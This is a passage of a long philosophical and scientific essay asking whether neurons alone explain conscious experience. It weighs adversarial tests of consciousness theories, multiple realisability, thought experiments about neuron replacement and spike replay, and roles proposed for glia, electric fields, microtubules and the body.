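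The workspace theory did worst on the second question. It predicts that prefrontal areas respond both when an image appears and when it disappears, because both events change what a person experiences. Of 655 prefrontal recording sites, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none responded at both times. The method could detect this pattern, since it did so at ten sites in visual areas.

Integrated information theory passed the agreed test on this question because 25 of 657 sites at the back of the cortex stayed active for about as long as the image was visible. But only 8 of the 53 sites that responded selectively to faces did this, and information about which way a face was turned faded after about half a second, although people could still see the face.

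On the third question, the agreed measure supported neither theory's prediction. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at high frequencies between early visual areas and the areas that respond to faces or objects. The researchers found only brief synchrony at lower frequencies, and the brain's immediate response to the image explained most of it. This was the most direct challenge to the theory, though only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. An exploratory analysis using a different measure did find brief connections with the prefrontal cortex at the time the workspace theory predicted.

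These failures do not refute either theory's central idea. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where and when the relevant activity occurs, and supporters could revise those claims while keeping the workspace or phi. Participants also saw the images clearly, so the experiment did not compare seeing with not seeing. The failures do not count against the neurons-alone view either, because the dispute was about which groups of neurons matter.

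The test also could not answer questions about single cells, because Ferrante and colleagues had no recordings from individual neurons. The electrodes inside the skull could miss information that a few scattered cells carry or that depends on which neighbouring cells fire.

### Later tests

*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a commentary on the result, notes that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. It argues that what researchers are measuring is a more important issue than whether the theories are too vague to test.

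Animal experiments could fill the gap at the level of single cells. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice. The protocol provides no results, but fixing the methods in advance makes it harder for supporters of either theory to reinterpret a failure.

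Albantakis describes an unusual prediction of integrated information theory that researchers are also testing. According to the theory, a silent neuron that could fire may contribute to an experience, because its connections are part of the system's structure of causes and effects. A neuron that cannot fire would not contribute in the same way. Disabling silent cells could therefore change what an animal or person experiences, even if no other neuron's firing changed. Changing the connections between neurons could also change an experience without changing their activity.

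If experiments confirm this, recording spikes would not be enough to explain an experience, no matter how many cells were recorded. The explanation would still be in terms of neurons, but it would have to include what they could have done as well as what they did.

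## Whether the cells or their organisation does the explaining

If an experience depends partly on how neurons would respond to other inputs, the way they affect one another may matter more than the cells themselves. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, whatever they are made of. Something other than neurons might have the same organisation as a brain. Neurons would then explain experience much as brass gears explain how a clock keeps time, although steel gears would work equally well.

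### One state in different brains

Multiple realisability is the claim that physically different systems can have the same mental state. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, used it against the view that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. That view requires a state that occurs in every animal in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam accepted that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals have evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every mental state, so one counterexample would refute it. He thought hunger, for instance, almost certainly has different physical bases in an octopus and a mammal.

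Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. An organism's functional organisation can be described by a table that gives, for every combination of current state and sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and movement. Two organisms with the same table have the same functional organisation, even if their bodies are very different. On this account, an organism is in pain if it has the right kind of table and receives inputs that normally signal damage. To avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain, Putnam added that no such organism can consist of parts that each have a table of that kind. He also noted that a body and a soul together could follow the table, so a functional account of pain does not by itself support the neurons-alone view.

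In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor extended the argument to psychology as a whole, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts. He accepted that every mental event is a physical event, but denied that each kind of mental event matches one kind of physical event. In neural terms, a law about hunger might become a law about "state A in humans, or state B in octopuses, or state C in lizards". Fodor thought such a list was very unlikely to count as a single kind of state in neuroscience.

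The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of an American who has just seen a car crash and dialled 9 and then 1. This person will almost certainly dial another 1, which is easy to predict from what they know and want. But countless patterns of neural activity and muscle movement could fit the same description, so a researcher who studied only those patterns would miss the generalisation.

These arguments count against identifying each type of mental state with one type of neural activity, but they give no reason to think that a person's pain involves anything besides that person's neurons. The philosopher David Lewis compared this to a lottery, which has only one winning number each week, but that number can be 3 one week and 61 another. Similarly, pain might be one neural state in humans and another in octopuses. Physicists already treat temperature this way. In a gas it is the average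 kinetic energy of the molecules, but a different account applies to solids, and even a vacuum can have a temperature.

A possible problem is that brains change with learning and injury, so the same mental state may have different physical bases in one person at different times. An account that applied only to one person at one moment would hardly be a general science. Bickle, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that countless arrangements of molecules give the same gas the same temperature, yet scientists regard temperature as a standard example of reduction.

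### Whether the same state ever has different bases

Bickle also doubts that mental states vary so much in their physical bases. He defends what he calls "ruthless" reduction, which explains mental states directly in terms of cells and molecules. In *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, Bickle (2021) counts work on lasting memories among this approach's successes. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different nervous systems, but all three rely on the same chain of molecular signals, involving a protein called CREB, to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Experimenters altered one protein in the chain and produced animals that could still form short-term memories but not lasting ones.

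Bickle expects to find shared mechanisms for other mental states too. Anything that affects behaviour has to work through the basic machinery of cells, and evolution changes the essential parts of that machinery very slowly because most changes to them are harmful. The philosopher Ken Aizawa replied that the proteins in the chain and their genes also differ between species.

The molecules are also not the whole explanation. CREB helps regulate sugar production in the liver, so its role in memory depends on organisation, meaning the neurons it acts in and the connections between them. The example also concerns how memories are stored, not what it is like to have one.

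Other critics argue that multiple realisability seems common only because philosophers describe minds loosely and brains precisely. "Hunger" covers whatever makes an animal look for food, while any difference in anatomy counts as a different brain state. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that mental and neural states match across species if both are described in equal detail. They pointed out that neuroscientists study monkeys to learn about human vision. Aizawa answered that researchers can learn from comparing species even if the same function has a different basis in each.

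Lawrence Shapiro made a related objection using corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal is irrelevant. If two devices really work differently, little may be true of both except that they remove corks. Octopus and human eyes, a common example of multiple realisation, contain different pigments and focus light differently, but they also respond to different light and react at different speeds. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of ferret embryos to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, the animals could see, but not as well as normal ferrets.

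Aizawa replies to Shapiro that differences between parts can cancel out, leaving exactly the same function. For example, doubling all of the threshold unit's weights and its threshold leaves its response to every input unchanged. So the same function can have different physical bases, at least in simple systems. It is much harder to tell whether the same experience can have different physical bases too, because nobody can check whether pain feels the same to an octopus as to a person.

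### A chip whose every part was known

Bickle expects the smallest relevant parts of a mental state to explain it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how far researchers can get with detailed information about parts by studying a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run classic video games.

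Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike. They then applied standard methods from neuroscience:

- **Removing parts.** They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. Someone might conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors", but these parts carry out simple steps, such as adding, that a particular game happens to need.
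- **Matching activity to output.** Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five examples shown was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- **Averaging over regions.** The combined activity of nearby transistors showed rhythms similar to those in brain recordings. The rhythms were by-products and revealed little about how the chip processes information.
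- **Inferring influence.** A statistical method correctly identified some of the effects that one region had on another, but missed others.
- **Condensing the data.** Reducing the activity of the transistors to six patterns revealed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but not how it carries out instructions.

The chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and the researchers could observe or change any part. However, Jonas and Kording simulated only the start-up of each game, and they acknowledge that removing transistors might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also accept that brains differ from processors in many ways.

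The methods were at fault, because transistors and their connections fully account for what the chip does. The simulation reproduces the games from nothing else. So if neuroscientists recorded every neuron and still did not understand the mind, this would not show that the mind involves anything besides neurons. But the result is also a reason not to expect an explanation from ever smaller parts. Engineers can explain the chip without mentioning transistors, by saying that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. Other hardware can follow the same steps, as the simulation did, so for a video game the organisation is what matters.

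### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that the same is true of experience. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, sets out the main argument as Chalmers developed it in a 1996 book:

1. Suppose that Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. A robot has the same functional organisation as Dave, down to the smallest detail that affects behaviour, but it has silicon chips instead of neurons and no experience.
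2. Imagine a series of cases between the two, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does the same job. Behaviour is the same in every case.
3. Dave is conscious and the robot is not, so somewhere in the series experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron switches off a vivid experience. Nothing else in nature works like this, and there would be no reason for the change to happen at that neuron and not another.
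5. If it fades, someone halfway along the series, called Joe, sees pale pink where Dave sees bright red, and hears a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. But Joe says that the colours are bright and the crowd is loud. He also believes it, if beliefs depend on functional organisation, because his is the same as Dave's.
6. It is very implausible that a rational person whose brain is functioning normally could be so wrong about his own experience. So experience neither vanishes nor fades, and the robot is conscious after all.

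Chalmers used a similar argument, about experiences that change without the person noticing, to conclude that the robot's experience would be exactly like Dave's. He thought that laws of nature link experience to organisation, not that experience is nothing but organisation. If he is right, neurons are enough for experience only because of what they do, and anything that did the same would be enough too.

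The argument applies only if such replacements are possible. A chip that imitated a threshold unit would not be enough, because the replacement would have to reproduce everything a neuron's dendrites contribute to its responses. Block also objects to the claim that Joe's brain is functioning normally. Joe's ability to judge his own experience has failed completely, and calling this normal just because his functional organisation matches Dave's begs the question. Similarly, people with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, although unlike Joe they have obvious brain damage that affects how their brains work.

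Mogensen resists the argument without supposing that Joe makes any such mistake. Suppose Dave's experience is a particular pattern of activity across his whole brain, and must be brain activity, just as water must be H₂O. As neurons are replaced, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still brain activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the metal with gold one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether Joe still has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely does not have a faint one. There is no single neuron whose replacement ends the experience.

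This answer depends on two controversial assumptions. One is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. If a bronze statue is turning into gold, a description of how much of each metal it contains seems complete. But if Joe burns his hand, it seems he must either feel something or not. Mogensen replies that evolution from single cells to humans was gradual, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be very hard to believe. He adds that "brain activity" is clearly vague, so anyone who insists that consciousness cannot be vague is close to assuming that it is not brain activity.

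Some philosophers think that every vague term has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On their view, one particular replacement would end Dave's experience. Mogensen argues that this would not be so strange. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, more faintly each time. The handwriting fades, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the sentence is gone. The brain state that carries an experience could likewise degrade while the colours in the experience stay vivid until the end.

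Mogensen also assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. If surgeons replaced only Joe's visual neurons, and the remaining neurons could support sounds and feelings by themselves, Joe would have an experience without sight yet still believe he could see. Chalmers's objection would return. Mogensen has to say that Joe does not lose the visual part of his experience separately, because the whole pattern either counts as brain activity or does not. Some theories reject this and hold that activity in one visual area can be conscious by itself. But on those theories people can have experiences they cannot report, which weakens Chalmers's assumption that people judge their own experiences accurately.

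Chalmers's argument therefore does not rule out a theory on which experience requires neurons, and Mogensen's reply does not show that the robot would lack experience.

### Replaying a brain's spikes

Chalmers kept the causes and effects the same and changed the material. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) did roughly the opposite in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* In their thought experiment, researchers record every spike in a woman's brain while she looks at a green light and presses a button to report seeing it. They then use electrodes to make each neuron repeat the same spikes, overriding all other input, so the neurons no longer make one another fire. She presses the button again because the neurons that control her finger are firing too. The question is whether she sees green.

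The researchers then disconnect her neurons in stages while the electrodes continue the replay. The table shows what each answer implies.

| What the researchers do | If she does not see green | If she sees green |
|---|---|---|
| Replay all the spikes | The spikes alone are not enough for the experience | Neurons need not make one another fire |
| Use light to block all the synapses in her brain | Chemical events at synapses matter, even when they do not affect the spikes | Neurons need no working connections |
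| Cut out her visual cortex and move it away | A physical cut or a greater distance matters, although blocking the synapses did not | Repeated cuts could leave scattered cells that still share an experience |

It is hard to stop between these stages. The spikes are the same throughout, so anyone who thinks that spikes alone produce experience seems committed to saying that the scattered brain is conscious. During the replay the neurons are like James's twelve men, each doing its part alone, so by his reasoning the woman stops seeing green as soon as the replay begins. Integrated information theory also implies this, because the replay removes the neurons' power to affect one another. Gidon and colleagues found nothing in the global workspace theory that clearly rules out a conscious scattered brain, although they thought its supporters might resist that conclusion.

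Someone who holds the neurons-alone view can say that the woman does not see green during the replay, because the joint activity of neurons includes their effects on one another as well as their spikes.

The experiment is far beyond current technology. The largest recording system that Gidon and colleagues cite has 65,536 channels, or about one for every 1.3 million neurons in a human brain. But they suggest that visual implants could provide some evidence. Blind people can see spots of light or simple shapes when electrodes stimulate their visual cortex. If experience depends on neurons affecting one another, then beyond some point, controlling more neurons should make the person see less.

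In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) used a simulated network of five neurons to raise a further problem. Green light made all five fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. The team recorded the response to green and replayed it using a device that monitors each neuron and injects current only if its voltage departs from the recording. Under red light, the device supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. Under green light, all five fired without any current from the device.

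In the second case, the device changed neither the activity nor its causes. But it changed how the network would have responded to other colours, since any colour would now have produced the same response. If an experience depends on a system's full functional organisation, switching on a device that has no effect on the activity could alter or even end the experience. Gidon and colleagues consider this a paradox.

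A functionalist could accept the result. A thermostat with its switch glued on is useless as a thermostat, even on a cold day when the switch would have been on anyway. The same claim about experience is odder, because what someone feels now would depend on what would have happened if the light had been red. Alternatively, experience might depend on the causes and effects that actually occur among the neurons. The woman would then see green if the device stayed inactive, but not if it forced her neurons to fire. This view needs only neurons and their effects on one another, but it gives up the idea that a system's full functional organisation determines its experience.

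### The biological view

Searle called his position biological naturalism. He held that brain processes cause experience just as stomach processes cause digestion, and that a computer simulation of digestion cannot digest a pizza. He concluded that reproducing the brain's functional organisation is not enough to produce experience, because a system also needs the brain's power to cause it.

The comparison helps only if experience resembles digestion. Simulating a stomach digests nothing, but simulating a calculator produces real answers, and the dispute is over whether experience is more like digestion or calculation. Gidon and colleagues note that replaying the activity of a stomach's own cells would digest food, so if experience resembled digestion in every way, their replay should produce experience. Searle could accept this if the relevant powers were still intact, for example in how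 spikes travel along axons. But his view is hard to test because he did not specify which powers matter.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also defends a form of biological naturalism, gives a more specific reason why biology might matter. He links experience to the brain's constant work of predicting and regulating the state of the body to keep it alive. On this view, experience depends on more than the pattern of signals between neurons, and a system that is not alive may be unable to have experiences.

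These disagreements are central to the current dispute over whether a digital artificial intelligence could be conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sorted 14 objections by how strong a conclusion each supports. Some deny only that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which leaves open whether a digital machine could have whatever else is needed. Others hold that the right organisation would be very hard or impossible to achieve in a digital system. For example, someone could believe that consciousness is a form of computation but deny that digital computers can have it, because they think the computation must use continuously varying quantities. Campero and colleagues disagree among themselves about the objections, but argue that the possibility of digital consciousness deserves attention unless people are certain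 that at least one objection succeeds.

Gidon and colleagues (2025) think the greater risk is believing that machines are conscious when they are not. Programs that converse like people can mislead our intuitions, and concern for machines that feel nothing could reduce concern for people. But their argument from the inactive device applies to computation in both neurons and computers. If it works, something other than computation gives brains experiences, and a machine might have that too. Gidon and colleagues suggest that the physical makeup of a living brain is what matters, because it determines how the brain would behave in other conditions. A computer's physical makeup also determines how it would behave, so they still have to show why only the brain's kind produces experience.

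## What besides neurons may matter: glia, electric fields and the body

Even if only living brains have experiences, neurons may not be the only part of the brain that matters. The brain also contains glia and electric fields that surround its cells, and it belongs to a body that moves through the world. If experience depends on any of these in its own right, the neurons-alone view is false as it stands.

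An explanation of the mind that included glia, electric fields and the body would still be physical, because these are as physical as neurons. It would go beyond physical science only if it also needed a soul or the basic laws that Chalmers proposes to link brain states to experience.

Something can affect consciousness without refuting the neurons-alone view. A person whose heart stops loses consciousness within seconds, but this happens because neurons need blood, and it doesn't suggest that experience is partly in the heart. Glia, electric fields or the rest of the body would threaten the view only if changing them could change an experience while everything the neurons did stayed the same, and nobody can yet run that experiment.

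### Glia

The most studied glia are astrocytes, star-shaped cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. They clear away the glutamate and potassium that active neurons release, which would otherwise build up and damage the neurons. Astrocytes do not fire spikes, but their internal calcium level rises and falls, usually more slowly than neurons respond. They can also release chemicals that act on nearby neurons.

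For about 80 years researchers assumed that noradrenaline, which neurons release when an animal is alert, acts directly on other neurons. Reynolds (2025), in *Overlooked cell type orchestrates brain rewiring*, describes experiments on mice by Thomas Papouin's group at Washington University. As expected, noradrenaline weakened synapses. It still did so after the group removed the neurons' ability to detect it, but not after the group removed the astrocytes' ability to detect it. Astrocytes were responding to the noradrenaline and releasing a second chemical onto the synapses.

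Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced a similar chain through to behaviour. They held young zebrafish in a gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them, which made the fish try to swim along. When swimming had no effect on the stripes, the fish struggled harder and then gave up for tens of seconds. Noradrenaline neurons drove both phases, but only the giving up depended on the fish's counterpart of astrocytes. These cells released ATP, enzymes outside the cells turned it into adenosine, and adenosine excited neurons that suppress swimming. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made the fish less likely to give up but did not affect the struggling.

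Astrocytes also influence memory. Bukalo, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory*, taught mice that a tone predicted a shock to the feet. Astrocytes in the amygdala, a region important for fear, then began to respond to the tone, and responded less as the mice learned that it had become harmless. The mice froze less at the tone when the researchers disrupted the astrocytes' calcium signals, and more when they boosted the signals. The disruption did not substantially change the overall activity of the region's neurons, but it reduced the number that became more responsive to the tone after the shocks.

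In each case the astrocytes affected behaviour by changing the activity of neurons, so a model that contains only neurons and synapses will sometimes predict that activity wrongly. But the experiments don't show that astrocytes contribute to experience in any other way. A mouse that freezes less may also feel less fear, and the change in its neurons' responses could fully explain why.

Experiments on anaesthesia bear more directly on consciousness. According to the review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, several anaesthetics suppress calcium signals in the cortex's astrocytes even while neurons still respond to a touch on the whiskers. In *Parabrachial nucleus astrocytes regulate wakefulness and isoflurane anesthesia in mice*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave astrocytes in part of the brainstem an engineered receptor that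 let a drug activate them. Over four hours, mice that received the drug were awake for about 200 minutes, compared with 97 minutes after an inactive injection. They also came round from the anaesthetic isoflurane in 112 seconds instead of 182. But in *Activation of astrocytes in the basal forebrain in mice*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reported that activating astrocytes in a different arousal region helped isoflurane to produce unconsciousness and slowed recovery.

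The opposite results suggest that the effect depends on which neurons the astrocytes influence. It may also be wrong to say that the drug activated the astrocytes. When Bukalo and colleagues used the same kind of receptor in the amygdala, astrocyte calcium activity rose for some minutes and then stayed low for at least two hours. Liu and colleagues gave the drug an hour before the anaesthetic, so the astrocytes may have been unusually quiet when the anaesthetic followed. The review leaves open whether astrocytes can cause a switch between states or only alter how sensitive the brain is to a drug. The researchers counted a mouse as unconscious if it failed to roll over when they put it on its back, a test that a person having vivid experiences under ketamine might also fail.

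*The Astroglia Syncytial Theory of Consciousness* (Robertson, 2025) makes the much bolder claim that astrocytes are the seat of consciousness. Small channels join astrocytes into a network that extends throughout the cortex, and Robertson argues that this network could combine information that neurons process in separate places. Critics of an earlier version objected that calcium waves cross the network too slowly to keep up with changes in experience. Robertson replies that electrical signals cross it as fast as they cross networks of neurons.

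The evidence for that reply also indicates that the joined cells keep almost the same voltage, and such a network seems badly suited to distinguishing a face from a voice. Robertson also counts the cerebellum's astrocytes as part of the network, yet people who lose much of the cerebellum still see, hear and feel pain. If the theory were right, experience would still have a physical explanation, but neurons would mostly supply the astrocytes with information.

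### Electric fields

When currents flow through many neurons at once, they change the voltage of the fluid between cells. This slightly shifts the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons, even if no synapse connects them. Neuroscientists call the effect ephaptic coupling.

In 2011 Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues measured how electric fields affect neurons in slices of rat cortex. Fields about as weak as those in a living brain shifted the voltage at a neuron's cell body by less than half a millivolt, whereas a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to reach its firing threshold. But when a neuron was already close to firing, the field affected the timing of its spikes, especially if the field changed slowly.

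The molecular geneticist Johnjoe McFadden argues that experience occurs in the brain's electromagnetic field. In the theory he published in 2002, neurons pass their information to the field, and the field influences the neurons in return. The conscious part of the field is the part that affects neurons and so can influence what a person says and does. Neurons' effects on the field add up when they fire together and largely cancel when they fire out of step. McFadden uses this to explain why attention and awareness often accompany synchronous firing.

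The theory's main attraction is that it seems to explain the unity of experience, because a field is continuous while spikes occur in separate cells. But continuity may not be enough. A field varies in strength from point to point, and it extends outside the skull, where it overlaps with the fields of other people's brains and of household wiring. McFadden therefore has to explain what makes one region of it a single subject. He could answer that the conscious region is the one that acts on a particular brain's neurons, but then those neurons, rather than the field, would explain the unity.

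Synchrony is also an uncertain guide to consciousness. Neurons are highly synchronised during many epileptic seizures and in deep sleep, when people often have no experience. McFadden can reply that the resulting field is strong but carries little information. In the 1950s, the psychologists Karl Lashley and Roger Sperry tested an older field theory by placing metal foil, pins or wires in the visual cortex of monkeys and cats. The metal should have distorted the brain's currents, but the animals could still recognise shapes almost as well as before. Those experiments targeted steady currents, so they are weaker evidence against a theory about rapidly changing fields.

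The slice experiments support McFadden's prediction that the brain's field affects neurons. They fit equally well with the view that the field is just another way for neurons to influence each other and that experience belongs to the neurons. To test between the two views, an experimenter would have to alter the conscious part of the field without altering any neuron's firing. That is impossible on McFadden's theory, because the conscious part is the part that alters the firing. The neuroscientist Susan Pockett avoids this problem by holding that conscious patterns in the field need not affect behaviour, but then it is hard to see how anyone could report them.

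A field theory of this kind is physical, and it adds less to the neurons-alone view than it seems to. The brain's field comes mostly from currents across the membranes of its neurons, so "the joint activity of neurons" could reasonably include the field.

### Microtubules

Microtubules are protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton and serve as tracks for moving materials around the cell. Their place in theories of consciousness comes from an argument about mathematics by the physicist Roger Penrose. Gödel's theorems show that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Penrose believed that mathematicians can see such truths, and concluded that their understanding cannot consist of following rules and that no computer could reproduce it.

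Penrose looked for the missing ingredient in quantum physics. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states until it settles into one, a change physicists call collapse. Penrose proposed that gravity causes collapse in a way that no program can simulate. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules. In the theory the two developed in the 1990s, a coordinated collapse across many microtubules is a moment of experience.

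Most of the experimental support comes from studies of anaesthesia. The review of anaesthetic mechanisms reports that anaesthetics can alter the stability of microtubules, and that rats and mice given isoflurane take longer to lose the ability to right themselves if they have received epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules. In the rat experiment, published in 2024, the average delay was about a minute. In 2022, other researchers announced that energy from light travelled further along microtubules than they expected, and that anaesthetics reduced the effect.

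These findings do not require a quantum theory of consciousness. Neurons use microtubules to carry supplies to their synapses, so a drug that stabilises them could change how neurons signal in ordinary ways. The light experiments used microtubules in test tubes, without many of the proteins that surround them in a living cell. The review concludes only that microtubules are a possible target of anaesthetics.

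The main physical objection is that the brain is warm and wet, so collisions with surrounding molecules quickly destroy delicate quantum combinations. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a combination in a microtubule would last at most about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, while neurons take thousandths of a second to respond. Using different assumptions, Hameroff and two colleagues calculated up to a ten-thousandth of a second, which is still too short unless something in the cell provides extra protection. In 2022 a group of Italian physicists reported that they had looked for the radiation that the simplest form of gravity-related collapse should produce, and had not found it.

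The philosopher Patricia Churchland rejected the proposal in the 1990s. She and Rick Grush pointed out that colchicine, a gout drug, breaks up microtubules but does not make patients unconscious. Penrose and Hameroff replied that little of the drug reaches the brain. Churchland also objected that quantum events in microtubules would explain no more than pixie dust in the synapses, because the theory does not explain how these events produce experiences.

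In *More neural than thou (reply to churchland)*, Hameroff describes Churchland's position as "neuralism", the claim that patterns of firing, triggered by chemical synapses, will completely explain experience. The title is a fair joke, because microtubules are inside neurons. If Hameroff were right, neurons alone might still explain experience, and neuroscientists would have been studying the wrong part of them. He is also right if he means that firing and chemical synapses leave a lot out, as the work on dendrites, glia and fields shows. But that work needs only ordinary chemistry and electricity, so it supports a more detailed version of Churchland's view and does not support quantum collapse.

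Churchland was also arguing against Searle and Chalmers. Penrose and Hameroff's proposal departs further from neuroscience than Searle's biological view, but less than Chalmers's appeal to basic laws. It requires new physics, and they have also suggested that simple quantum collapses everywhere involve a trace of experience, which would make experience a basic feature of nature.

### Experience as something an organism does

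In *Out of Our Heads* (2009), the philosopher Alva Noë argued that people are wrong to look for consciousness inside the head. He thinks it is more like dancing, which a whole person does in response to music, a floor and often a partner, than like digestion, which happens in the stomach. On this view, a brain is necessary for experience but not enough.

Noë's case begins with perception. Someone looking at a tomato sees only the front, yet it looks like a whole tomato. Noë explains this by the person's practical grasp of how the view would change if she moved her head or turned the tomato. In 2001, he and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan proposed that seeing differs from hearing because of such patterns of movement and change. The ferrets that could see with a part of the brain that normally handles hearing fit this idea, because the signals reaching that region changed with the animals' movements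 in the way that visual signals do.

Devices for blind people provide further support. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita connected a camera to a grid of vibrating points pressed against the user's back. People who moved the camera themselves learned to recognise objects and came to perceive those objects as in front of them. When someone else controlled the camera, they felt only a pattern on their skin.

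Block replied that such evidence shows what causes experience, not what it consists of. Moving the camera may train the brain to use the signals, but the experience may still consist only of the resulting brain activity. Dreams are evidence for Block's view, because a dreamer can see a street and feel that she is running down it while her eyes are closed and most of her muscles are paralysed. Noë has answered that dreams are less stable and detailed than waking perception, and may draw on abilities the dreamer acquired while awake.

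Both points may be true, but an unstable experience is still an experience, and past encounters with streets can affect tonight's dream only through the traces they left in the body, mostly in the brain. So dreams are a serious problem for the claim that every experience requires interaction with the surroundings at the time. They are not evidence against the weaker claim that a brain could never have developed the capacity for experience without a body and a world. Someone who accepts the neurons-alone view can agree with that, just as someone who thinks an engine alone drives a car can agree that a factory had to build the engine.

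### Cortex cut off from the body

A dreaming brain still receives signals from the body and the brainstem. Surgery can remove nearly all of them. In hemispherotomy, a treatment for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect a diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain and leave it in place with its blood supply. Patients wake up and describe their experiences using the other hemisphere, but nobody can question the isolated one.

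Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared EEG recordings of ten awake children before and after this surgery. The surgery disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in three. Between 7 and 35 months later, the isolated cortex was producing large waves slower than two a second. The researchers also measured how steeply the signal's strength fell from low to high frequencies, which tracks consciousness in sleep and anaesthesia. On this measure, the isolated cortex was between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the opposite hemisphere matched wakefulness.

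Colombo and colleagues provisionally concluded that the isolated cortex has reduced awareness or none. They note that slow waves do not guarantee unconsciousness. People woken from the deepest non-REM sleep report no experience only about 70 per cent of the time. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. Electrodes on the scalp could also miss a small region that is more active than the rest.

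Brain scans of isolated hemispheres are harder to interpret. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two children and found that activity in the isolated hemisphere resembled that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied 26 patients, eight of whom had enough intact tissue to analyze the isolated side. In those eight, activity in key parts of the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember, still rose and fell together. However, the network's usual tendency to be more active when certain other regions are less active, and vice versa, was weaker.

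Bauer and colleagues consider this network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and think any awareness in the isolated hemisphere is probably reduced. Colombo and colleagues add that such networks can persist in coma and under general anaesthesia. Both groups suggest using the perturbational complexity index to measure how the isolated cortex responds to a magnetic pulse.

If that test or another showed that isolated cortex has experiences, it would be strong evidence against Noë's claim that experience requires ongoing interaction with the world. Finding no experience there would not establish his claim, because the surgery cuts the cortex off from the thalamus and brainstem, whose neurons keep it awake, as well as from the body and the surroundings. The healthy hemisphere loses its connections to the other half of the cortex but keeps those to the thalamus and brainstem, and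 its EEG does not slow significantly. The slow waves in the isolated cortex therefore probably come from losing input from other neurons, which the neurons-alone view can easily explain.

### Whether a brain can see

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raise a different kind of objection. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that only a whole person or animal sees, thinks or decides. On their view, the claim that a brain or a neuron does so is meaningless rather than false. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Much like the fallacy of division, it describes a part in terms that make sense only for the whole.

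Many scientists write in the way Bennett and Hacker criticise. Crick wrote that what people see is "what your brain believes is there". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* also gives the example of the biologist J. Z. Young, who held that brains encode knowledge as books or computers record it. Bennett and Hacker build on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that only living human beings, and things that behave like them, can be said to see or to be blind. We learn what "see" means from what people do, such as looking, pointing and avoiding obstacles. A brain does none of this, so nothing would count as a brain seeing or failing to see. They think neuroscientists have kept Descartes's picture of an inner thing that does a person's thinking, but replaced the soul with the brain.

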